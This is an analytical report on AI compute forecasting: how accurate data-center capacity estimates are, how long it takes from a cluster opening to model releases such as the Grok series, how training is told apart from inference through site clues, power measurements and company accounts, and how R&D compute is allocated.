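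A forecast can underestimate a site's eventual capacity even when its dates are too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. By the end of November 2026, its database listed 1.48 million, 6% more. But subtracting Colossus 1 from SpaceX's September total leaves about 1.38 GW. At 2 kW per Blackwell GPU, that would be about 1.75 million H100e if all of it were at Colossus 2. By the company's figures, the site reached its first gigawatt late and then grew faster than Epoch AI had expected.

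### Which estimates hold up

The table brings together the main comparisons. A ratio above 1 means that the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate and date published | Confirmed or implied figure | Ratio | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 server power, start of 2026 | About 290 MW from cooling, January 2026 | About 480 MW installed | 0.6 | Good, but running and installed capacity differ |
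| Colossus 2 server power, end of March 2026 | 430 MW, revised in mid-2026 | About 680 MW installed | 0.63 | Weak: the estimate uses the same filing |
| Colossus 1 power | 200–500 MW, late 2025 | 300 MW expected | 0.7–1.7 | Weak: the reference was already public |
| Colossus 1 GPUs | 230,000, September 2025 | Over 220,000 | At most 1.05 | Weak: the company probably supplied both |
| Nvidia Hopper shipments | 4.3 million, early 2026 | 4 million | 1.08 | Weak: Epoch AI adjusted prices to the disclosure |
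| Nvidia Blackwell shipments | 2.54 million, early 2026 | 3 million | 0.85 | Partial: published after the disclosure |
| Trainium2 total | 2.5 million, January 2026 | 1.4 million | 1.8 | Good |
| Abilene running power | 0.6 GW, April 2026 | 0.3 GW | 2.0 | Good |
| Anthropic's 2025 compute spending | $6.8 billion, press report | About $7.2 billion | 0.94 | Partial: both come from Anthropic's accounts |

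The estimates closest to the confirmed figures are mostly the least independent of the confirming source. In the three cases in the table where the estimate came first and was made without information from that source, the error was at least 40%. Three cases are too few to show that trackers are usually wrong by that much, and large corrections attract more attention than small ones. But these cases are a good reason not to treat the close matches for Hopper or Colossus 1 as typical.

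Estimates have been fairly accurate when they converted a known number of chips into power, or known revenue into a number of chips. They have been less accurate when the analyst also had to guess which buildings were running, or what share of a company's chips were at the observed sites. More precise measurements of cooling fans wouldn't have prevented the errors in the estimates for Trainium2 or Abilene.

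Estimates of Nvidia's total shipments seem likely to be off by around 10%, and estimates for a single generation by somewhat more. Estimates of the capacity running at a growing site can be off by a factor of two in any given month, even when the planned size of each building is well known. This error usually shrinks after a few months, as the buildings that may or may not have opened become a smaller share of the total. Estimated opening dates need a margin of several months, mostly to allow for late openings.

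Several other estimates have barely been checked against confirmed figures. Google hasn't disclosed its TPU volumes, analysts disagree widely about Huawei's shipments, and estimates of Chinese data-center capacity rely on assumptions about chips that no outsider has counted. Trackers also have little confirmation of computing capacity at individual Microsoft, Meta and Google sites. Even at the Colossus sites, where the evidence is unusually good, SpaceX reports how many chips it has installed and how much power they could draw, but not how heavily it uses them.

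## The delay between a new cluster and the models trained on it

A forecaster who knows when a cluster opened still has to estimate when a model trained on it will come out. Workers first install and test the chips. The developer then carries out the main training run, refines and tests the model, and releases it.

| Stage | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sale to working chip | 6 weeks to 6 months | Epoch AI's assumption |
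| First rack to first training | 19 days | Colossus 1 |
| Main training run | Up to 4 months | Grok 3 |
| Later training and testing, up to release | 6 to 7 weeks | Grok 3 and Grok 4.5 |

Only the first row describes the whole industry. The others come from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the Grok models and builds unusually fast, so other developers may take longer.

### From sale to operation

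The deployment lag is the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value. Nvidia and other chip companies record a sale after delivery, but the first buyer may be a server maker that still has to assemble the machines and ship them to a cloud company. The lag excludes the earlier wait between order and delivery. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that wait at very roughly half a year for tens of thousands of GPUs.

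Detailed evidence on the lag is scarce. Epoch AI's main example is CoreWeave, which once reported a delay of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025, it was earning money "within weeks". In CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said that fitting out a "powered shell", a finished building with electricity, takes one to two months on average. Revenue typically starts by the third month. CoreWeave's business depends on installing chips quickly, so its delays are probably shorter than average.

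The wait can be much longer if the chips are ready before the building. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), CoreWeave said that its equipment and other assets not yet in service had risen by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion, and blamed the increase on a late data center developer. At SemiAnalysis's estimated price for GB200 racks, $2.8 billion would buy about 60,000 GPUs, although some of the money must have gone to other equipment.

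New chip designs can also cause delays. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (January 2025) relayed a report that early Blackwell racks were overheating and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were scaling back their orders. According to Epoch AI, the heating problems reportedly delayed many GB200 systems for months, even after cloud companies had received them. As a result, an unusually small share of the chips sold was running in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the later GB300.

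If such delays persisted, customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install. Continued strong sales therefore suggest that most earlier chips went into service. This inference works only in hindsight, because customers can stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply.

### Why an average lag misstates deployed capacity

Suppose the cumulative number of chips sold grows *g*-fold a year. The share in operation is then:

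Share running = average of g^(−lag in years)

With 2.5-fold annual growth and the same lag for every chip, about 89% of all chips sold would be running if the lag were half a quarter, 80% if it were one quarter, and 63% if it were two.

Real lags vary, and Epoch AI uses an extreme example to explain why this matters. Two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year, and the other third start work almost immediately. With 2.5-fold growth, the result depends on how an analyst summarizes the lags:

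| Calculation | Share running |
|---|---|
| Actual mix of lags | 60% |
| Mean lag of 8 months for every chip | 54% |
| Median lag of 12 months for every chip | 40% |

When sales grow fast, a large share of all chips ever sold were sold recently. Some of these are already running, but a uniform one-year lag counts every chip sold in the past year as idle, so it underestimates the number running. Using the mean lag also underestimates it, though by less.

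Using the mean lag causes little error when lags are more ordinary. If half the chips took half a quarter to start running and the other half took two quarters, 76% would be running, compared with an estimate of 75% from the mean lag. An analyst can safely use an average unless many chips are delayed for a long time, as in early 2025.

### Testing the cluster

A cluster can start training before all its chips are in place. At Colossus 1, xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to an Nvidia announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp. Training can't have used the whole cluster from the first day, because Epoch AI dates the first 25,000 GPUs to August 11, 2024, and the full 100,000 to September 2.

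Engineers also have to find the faults that appear when so many machines work on one job. R&D World describes problems with firmware, cables and flipped bits at the new cluster. A training run can continue between these interruptions, so testing often overlaps with the early part of the run instead of preceding it.

Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of how long a larger installation takes. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that some racks were in place in July 2025, and they counted enough chillers for about 110,000 GB200s on August 22. Epoch AI lists those chips as operational from October 19, about two months after the chiller count. That delay is close to CoreWeave's average, but xAI may have spent part of it waiting for power, since it had not fully connected the gas turbines in early September.

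### The main run and the later stages

The longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025, according to Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. That was about four months after the first 100,000 GPUs were running. xAI announced the model in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) on February 19, six to seven weeks after pretraining ended.

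Grok 4.5 took about as long to go from pretraining to release. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk announced around May 25, 2026, that the base model had finished training. Further training on examples was under way, and reinforcement learning was to follow. SpaceXAI released the model on July 8, just over six weeks after the announcement.

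These intervals include any safety testing of the finished models, but the dates don't show how long that testing took. A developer that tests more extensively, or gives outside testers more time, could need longer.

The announced release dates for Grok 3, Grok 4.5 and Grok 5 were all too early. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk as hoping to release Grok 3 by December 2024, but it came out about two months later. In May, he said Grok 4.5 would take two to three weeks, and it took more than twice that long. R&D World mentions an original target of the end of 2025 for Grok 5, but the model had still not come out on December 7, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

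### Clusters and their models

Each delay in the table starts on the date Epoch AI counts the chips as running. "Stated" means the developer named the cluster, and "inferred" means the link depends on other evidence.

| Chips running | Date | Model | Release | Delay | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: 100,000 | September 2, 2024 | Grok 3 | February 19, 2025 | 5.6 months | Stated |
| Colossus 1: 200,000 | February 17, 2025 | Grok 4 | By July 10, 2025 | 4.7 months | Stated for reinforcement learning |
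| Colossus 2: first 110,000 | October 19, 2025 | Grok 5 | Not out by December 7, 2026 | Over 13 months | Stated for the site |
| Colossus 2: 110,000 more | April 6, 2026, or earlier | Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | At least 3.1 months | Inferred |

When Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pretraining, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that the model had been trained on Colossus 1. xAI confirmed this when it released Grok 3.

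xAI said it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on its 200,000-GPU cluster. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) gives the release date. The delay of under five months may not include a new pretraining run on the larger cluster.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) says the company trained the model on "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs" but doesn't name the site. Colossus 2 is the likely site because Epoch AI lists 110,000 GB300s there and none at Colossus 1.

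The date those chips started running is less certain than their link to Grok 4.5. Epoch AI counts them as running from April 6, 2026, but SpaceX's reported power suggests that the company had installed most or all of them by the end of 2025. If so, the delay before Grok 4.5 was about six months instead of three. Measured from the first cluster at Colossus 2, it was almost nine. Forecasters comparing published delays therefore need to know which opening date each one uses.

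Grok 5 shows why Grok 3's delay shouldn't be treated as normal. 凤凰网 links Grok 5 to Colossus 2, citing a SpaceX filing, but this doesn't establish which of the site's clusters trained the model. Musk said in April 2026 that the site was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. The team also spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, which may account for some of the delay and would not be visible in satellite images.

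On November 10, Musk estimated that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. If he is right, it will appear about 15 to 16 months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 started running.

Opening dates are a weaker guide to which models were trained at Project Rainier, Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites than at xAI's two Colossus sites. xAI had few other places to train a large model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies. A Claude model released six months after Amazon expanded Rainier could have been trained on a different cluster. To infer a link between a model and a cluster, an analyst would need evidence such as the type and number of chips as well as a plausible date.

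### How a cluster limits a training run

A cluster's size also sets a maximum for the amount of computation in a training run:

Operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. It falls below 100% when chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and when faults interrupt the run. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit rate. For 100,000 H100s over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

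100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations

| Duration | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 200 days | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, although the chips are the same, mostly because of differences in training duration. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak rate and, at the same utilization, every figure in the table.

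Grok 3 provides a partial check. R&D World reports that training the model took around 200 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 GPUs for about 83 days. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, this comes to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole cluster could have supplied 4.3 × 10²⁶ in the roughly 125 days between September 2 and early January, so the run used about two-thirds of the available computation. xAI may have spent the rest of the time on tests and other experiments, or run the training on fewer chips for longer.

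Musk's statement that Grok 3 took ten times as much computation as Grok 2 is consistent with this. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Five times as many chips would give ten times the computation if xAI also ran them for twice as long. At 40% utilization, the 20,000 chips would have taken about 42 days to perform one-tenth of the computation estimated for Grok 3.

The same formula gives the minimum time a site would need to complete a run of a given size. The table assumes 40% utilization and chips that are half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

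| Site and date | H100e | Operations in 100 days | Days to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 292 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 278,000 | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 105 |
| Rainier's Indiana campus, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 62 |
| Stargate Abilene, October 2026 | 764,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 38 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 26 |

These are upper limits for a single site, since a data center may contain several clusters and a developer rarely uses all of them for one training run.

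A forecaster can use such limits to test announced dates. To release Grok 5 at the end of 2025 with six weeks for later training, xAI would have had to finish pretraining by about November 19. The first cluster at Colossus 2 could have done only about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations by then, roughly as many as Grok 3 used. A target in the first quarter of 2026 was more plausible. A run of 10²⁷ operations starting on October 19 could have finished around February 1, allowing a release in mid-March. The calculation rules out a much larger 16-bit run at that site by that date, but it doesn't predict that xAI would meet the target, which xAI missed.

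### What shortens or hides the delay

Opening a site in phases makes the delay look shorter because training can begin well before the site is complete. The second 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 were all running by February 17, 2025, and xAI announced Grok 3 two days later. Measuring from February 17 would give a delay of two days, but xAI had finished pretraining the model more than a month earlier.

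A forecaster can allow for growth by adding up the computation available in each phase. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100e for 169 days and 556,000 for the next 70 days, up to June 15, 2026. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the total is 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations before the site reached 1.1 million H100e. A forecaster who started counting in June would miss all of these operations. The seven models that Musk mentioned had to share this capacity, so no single run is likely to have used close to the total.

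Developers can also train a model across several sites. In ordinary pretraining, the chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model, and slow links between distant campuses can leave the chips idle. This kind of training across campuses remains uncommon, and Ontiveros and colleagues treat Google as the main exception. They called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster after setting aside Google, which they described as a "master of multi-datacenter-training".

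Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites, since many chips can work on separate attempts at a task and send back the results later. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.5 in a "highly asynchronous" way, with some attempts running for many hours while learning continued, but doesn't say whether it used more than one site. When a developer combines sites, the capacity of one cluster no longer limits the run, and the opening date of the newest site is a poor guide to when training began.

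A new cluster can improve an existing model faster than it can produce a new one. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), five weeks after Grok 4.5. Grok 3 and Grok 4.5 each took longer than that to go from the end of pretraining to release, so Grok 4.6 was probably either an upgrade to an existing model or the result of a run that started before Grok 4.5 came out.

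A company that rents a working cluster doesn't have to wait for installation. Anthropic gained access to Colossus 1 around the end of May 2026, when most of its chips had already been running for more than a year. For any Anthropic model trained there, the delay starts with the lease rather than the cluster's opening.

Part of the delay before a model's public release may be a period of internal use, so the release date gives only the latest date by which the capability existed. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that employees at the two companies could use the model before its public release. A forecaster who wants to know when AI might speed up a developer's own research should therefore look at the date of internal use, though outsiders often learn it later or not at all.

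### What an opening date can predict

A 100-day training run followed by six weeks of later training and testing takes almost five months. The delay for Grok 3 was close to this, and the delay for Grok 4 was slightly shorter. For Grok 4.5, the delay can be anywhere from three to nine months, depending on the starting date. It is therefore reasonable to expect a major model four to nine months after enough chips to train it are running, though there is a substantial chance that it will take more than a year. Four cases from one developer are too few to give that window a reliable probability.

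| Site and milestone | Date | Window for a major model |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, first building | September 30, 2025 | Late January to June 2026 |
| Rainier's Indiana campus, 700,000 chips | End of 2025 | May to September 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 (forecast) | July to December 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, all eight buildings | November 1, 2026 | March to July 2027 |

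These windows show when a model trained with the extra capacity could first be released. They don't identify the model, and they assume that the developer uses the new chips for a major training run soon after the chips start working.

Forecasts for sites under construction must also allow for an uncertain opening date. If the Goodnight site in Texas opened on schedule in October 2027, a major model would follow between February and July 2028. Epoch AI's margin of three months either way on the opening date widens that window to November 2027 through October 2028. The second half of the window deserves more weight, because both data centers and models have tended to be late.

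Forecasts that start from chip sales need to add the deployment lag. If a vendor records chips as sold on January 1, 2027, a lag of six weeks to six months would put them in service between mid-February and the start of July. Adding four to nine months gives a window from mid-June 2027 to the end of March 2028 for models trained on them. The delay could be shorter if the chips join a cluster where training is already under way.

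## Telling training capacity from inference capacity

A new cluster leads to a new model only if the developer trains on it. The developer may use the chips to serve customers instead, and the building looks the same either way. An operator can stop a training run, load a finished model onto the same chips and start serving customers without installing new equipment.

Operators can also switch chips between training and inference. Customer demand varies by hour, so a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour can use the spare ones for research at night. Most clusters therefore have no fixed training capacity for an outsider to measure.

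### What developers do with their chips

Forecasters need to separate the computing a developer uses for its largest training run from what it uses for other research and for serving customers. The largest run limits how much computation can go into the developer's best model. Other research and development (R&D) includes experiments, smaller models, abandoned runs and testing, and it's where developers find better training methods. Serving customers brings in revenue, which can pay for more chips.

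Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from inference, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and only the updates that follow are training. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, working out an update takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because the chips have to run the model and then work out the update.

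If a developer trained on every token the model generated, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. If it trained on only one token in four, the share would rise to 57%. Generation's share of chip time is probably higher, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they ran at only a fifth of their training speed, generation would take 63% of the chip time even if the developer used every token. These hypothetical figures show that much of the work in a training run can look like serving customers. Reinforcement learning was growing so fast in early 2025 that, according to Epoch AI, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they couldn't sustain that pace.

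It helps to ask two separate questions, what the chips are doing and whom the work is for:

| | For research and development | For customers |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a model | Pretraining, experiments, the updates in reinforcement learning | Adapting a model to one customer's data |
| Running a model | Attempts in reinforcement learning, testing, AI agents that do research | Chatbots, coding tools, other companies' products |

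Analysts can use power measurements, at best, to separate the rows of this table, and company accounts to separate the columns. Neither isolates the largest training run.

### Clues from the site

A very large campus is some evidence of training, since pretraining is easiest with all the chips in one place. A developer can spread inference over many small sites because customers' requests are independent of one another. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits in the 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory in a single GB200 rack. But a developer can also fill a large campus with copies of a finished model. A cluster of 110,000 GB200s has about 1,500 racks, enough for roughly 1,500 copies of that model. Small sites can also contribute to research by running experiments or generating attempts for a model to learn from in reinforcement learning.

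Distance from users is a weaker clue. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice. Remote sites can therefore serve customers, and companies can train models in cities, as xAI did with Grok 3 in Memphis.

The network inside the building would be more informative, but outsiders can't see it. Pretraining a large model requires fast links between racks, while serving one mostly requires them within a rack, so a cluster without fast links between racks is poorly suited to a large pretraining run. Having those links is much weaker evidence that a cluster is used for training, because an operator may pay for them just to keep that option.

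Most AI chips can handle both training and inference, so the type of chip is rarely enough to tell which one a cluster is for. Extra memory and fast 4-bit arithmetic are especially useful for inference, but developers also train on the newest Nvidia chips, which have both. For example, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on GB300s. Amazon's Trainium chips, despite their name, also run inference.

Batteries can be a sign of synchronized training. In each training step, thousands of chips compute together and then use less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second in which power drops by around 30%. If the chips at a site draw 200 MW at peak, power swings by about 60 MW every second, which can cause problems for generators and the grid. An operator that installs batteries to smooth such swings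 probably expects to train. But batteries also provide backup power and help a site through hours of high grid demand, and an observer can't tell from above which purpose they serve. Some smoothing equipment may also be hidden inside the racks.

The pattern of electricity use over days and weeks is another clue. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training runs thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while the power used for inference varies with customers' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers, which found that training peaked at about 97% of rated power and inference at about 79%. A steady load close to the maximum therefore suggests training, although an operator that fills quiet hours with research could produce a similar pattern. Trackers also rarely get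 hourly records for a single site.

An operator can pause a training run more easily than it can stop serving customers. If it agrees to cut its grid use when electricity demand is high, or buys backup generators for only part of a site, it may be planning to train there. Or it may have batteries or turbines that can take over.

Companies sometimes state a cluster's purpose, but the purpose can change with the tenant. SpaceX promotes its "AI training cluster" in its prospectus, yet by the time the prospectus came out, the company had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which can use the chips for training or inference.

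An analyst could reasonably combine several of these clues to judge whether a site is suitable for a large training run, but none of them shows what percentage of the site's chips are training on a given day.

### Classifying work from power measurements

Researchers have made more progress with direct measurements, mostly because governments would need a way to check compliance with any future limits on training. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia's GPUs, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second. They ran training, inference and unrelated programs such as graphics rendering, then used labeled examples to teach a classifier to recognize training. Some runs used up to eight GPUs.

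The other studies measured electricity from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step and the chip draws less power.

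In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but gave the program no examples of training. He recorded the GPU while it was idle, reading prompts, or generating text, and the program flagged any later activity that looked different.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from a whole facility's power use. Their method looks for the regular cycle of training steps. The cycle's frequency drifts because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the method divides the power record into overlapping 16-second slices and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one slice to the next. In their model, inference has no such steady cycle because requests start and finish at different times.

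| Study | Measurement | Test | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors on the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.9% | 3.1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the GPU's cable | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 94–100% | Not separate from the overall accuracy of 97% |
| Kimpson | Current in the GPU's cable | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | At least 99.9% | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
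| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Power of the whole facility | Simulated five-minute records | At least 96% | 1% |

Small error rates can add up at a large site. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 GPUs are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, their classifier would flag 9,890 of them along with about 2,750 others, so more than a fifth of its detections would be wrong. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

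Training share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (12.6% − 3.1%) / (98.9% − 3.1%) gives about 10%, the true share. The correction works only if the error rates at the site match those in the study, and they may not. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one type of data center GPU and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped but stayed above 90%.

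False alarms also add up over time. A 1% rate for each five-minute record means about three false alarms a day at a facility that only runs inference. Combining evidence over longer periods reduces this problem. Kimpson, for example, raises an alarm only when the program flags three of five consecutive windows, and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The facility method is closest to what a tracker would want, but has the weakest evidence because all the power records were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements and designed the inference part themselves. The main workload in the simulation also accounts for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power, and smaller runs at a mixed site would be harder to find. Real inference might also trigger the detector, because it can have a regular cycle too, for example when a company processes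 a large batch of documents.

The method also needs a fast meter. It worked with two or more readings per second, but its detection rate fell to 33% at one per second. Monthly bills and hourly load records are far too infrequent. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also flatten the signal, even if the operator installed them only to protect the grid.

Outside trackers can't use any of these methods yet, because they all need access to the chips, their cables or a dedicated meter at the site. The same is true of proposals to monitor the network traffic between chips. The three studies of real hardware used one to eight GPUs at a time, and detection rates fell considerably in some tests where the operator tried to disguise the training.

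Even a perfect classifier would count some reinforcement learning work as inference. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if the chip completes an update to the model during it, so a chip that spends an hour generating attempts for a training run is classed as doing inference. A regulator could therefore measure updates correctly and still underestimate how much of the site is helping to develop a new model.

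### What the accounts show

Company accounts are a better way to separate research from serving customers, at least for whole companies. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Training and research together made up 69% of the total. The reports spread the research cost over several years, so the amount used in 2024 may have been higher. Subtracting inference from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion leaves $5 billion, or 74%, for training and research.

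In 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI puts R&D compute at about $8 billion, half of the year's compute spending.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4–5 billion | $1.8 billion | 69–74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than $4.5 billion | less than $4.5 billion | over 50% |

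OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that R&D could have made up more than half of its computing spending in 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that R&D cost roughly $19 billion, including compute, salaries and other expenses. TechSpot adds that $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft. If all of the Microsoft money paid for computing, it would be 65% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, even before counting research on other companies' chips. But the payments may have covered other things, and the two totals may use different definitions, so 50% to 65% is a reasonable range.

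The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI, which took the $4.1 billion training cost from a press report. It derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. That 60% can include costs other than computing, in which case the true inference figure would be lower. The training and inference costs add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill, but the match is a weak check because the same publication reported all of these figures.

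There is less detail for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half total, most of which went to research. The research firm Sacra notes that the third-quarter expense of $9.86 billion also covers more than serving customers' requests.

By a rough calculation, research could still have taken the larger share of compute expense in the third quarter. If inference took less than half of the compute expense in the first half of the year, it cost less than 27.5% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue. At the same ratio, inference would have cost less than $4.7 billion on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or less than 47% of that quarter's compute expense. But Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term compute that quarter and cut some prices. If it used the expensive compute for customers, inference could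 easily have passed 50%.

Financial accounts also record spending rather than chip counts. If a developer uses expensive new chips for research and older, cheaper ones for customers, research will make up a larger share of its spending than of its chips.

### Google and Meta

Google's cloud business accounted for about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 and is forecast to account for "just over half" in 2026. That share isn't a measure of inference, because cloud customers such as Anthropic can train models on the chips they rent. The remaining compute supports search, advertising and other products as well as research. Epoch AI notes that Google didn't specify whether it was dividing up power, money or computing capacity.

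Another line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives a rough idea of DeepMind's research spending. Alphabet spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development, and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion. These totals also include legal costs, philanthropy and staff. Epoch AI estimates that AI research accounted for perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind paid less than $8,700 a year for each H100e.

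If half of that money went to computing, it would pay for at least 860,000 to 1.15 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks a figure over 1 million may be too high, but concludes that DeepMind had on the order of 1 million H100e for research, similar to OpenAI. The 50% share is an assumption, so this estimate is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's reported split.

At Meta, even chips used for training may not be training frontier models. The recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements are also large models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Meta forecast that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but recommendation systems could still have received only a minority of the AI chips. For example, if 70% of capital spending went to AI and the other 30% went to other parts of the core business, recommendation systems would need only 21% of capital spending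 to bring the core business to 51%. That is less than a third of the AI spending.

### From total research to the largest run

These shares put a rough upper limit on the chips available for research. For OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, the limit is:

1.74 million H100e × 1/2 ≈ 870,000 H100e

The 90% interval for OpenAI's total capacity gives a range of about 625,000 to 1.09 million for research. An R&D share of 65% would raise the central figure to 1.13 million. Both estimates apply the full-year split to the chips OpenAI had in December, which could be wrong if the company changed its priorities during the year.

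If OpenAI had used all 870,000 H100e for one 100-day run, it could have done about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. That is roughly ten times the estimate for Grok 3. But the chips were at many sites, and using them all for one run would have left none for other research.

Developers generally use only a small part of their R&D compute for the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Final runs also took a small fraction of R&D compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Excluding video models, MiniMax's final runs took about 12% of its R&D compute in 2025, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%, which Epoch AI describes as close to OpenAI's ratio.

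A company can use a small share of its annual computation for final training runs and still put a large share of its chips on one run. If OpenAI had 870,000 H100e for research throughout a year and used 12% of their time for final runs, that would equal using all of them for about 45 days, or about 390,000 of them for 100 days. Training several smaller models would divide that computation further. A low annual share does make it unlikely that the biggest cluster spends most of the year on a single final run.

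A company's largest disclosed training run can use far fewer GPUs than its training cluster contains. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s and was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

| Meta's chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| All AI chips it owned at the end of 2024 | over 700,000 |
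| Largest disclosed cluster | 100,000 |
| Largest disclosed training run of 2025 | 32,000 |

An estimate based on the whole cluster would have overstated the number of chips in the run by a factor of three, and one based on all of Meta's chips would have overstated it by a factor of more than 20. Meta may have used the rest of the cluster for experiments or smaller models, but it hasn't disclosed how it divided the chips.

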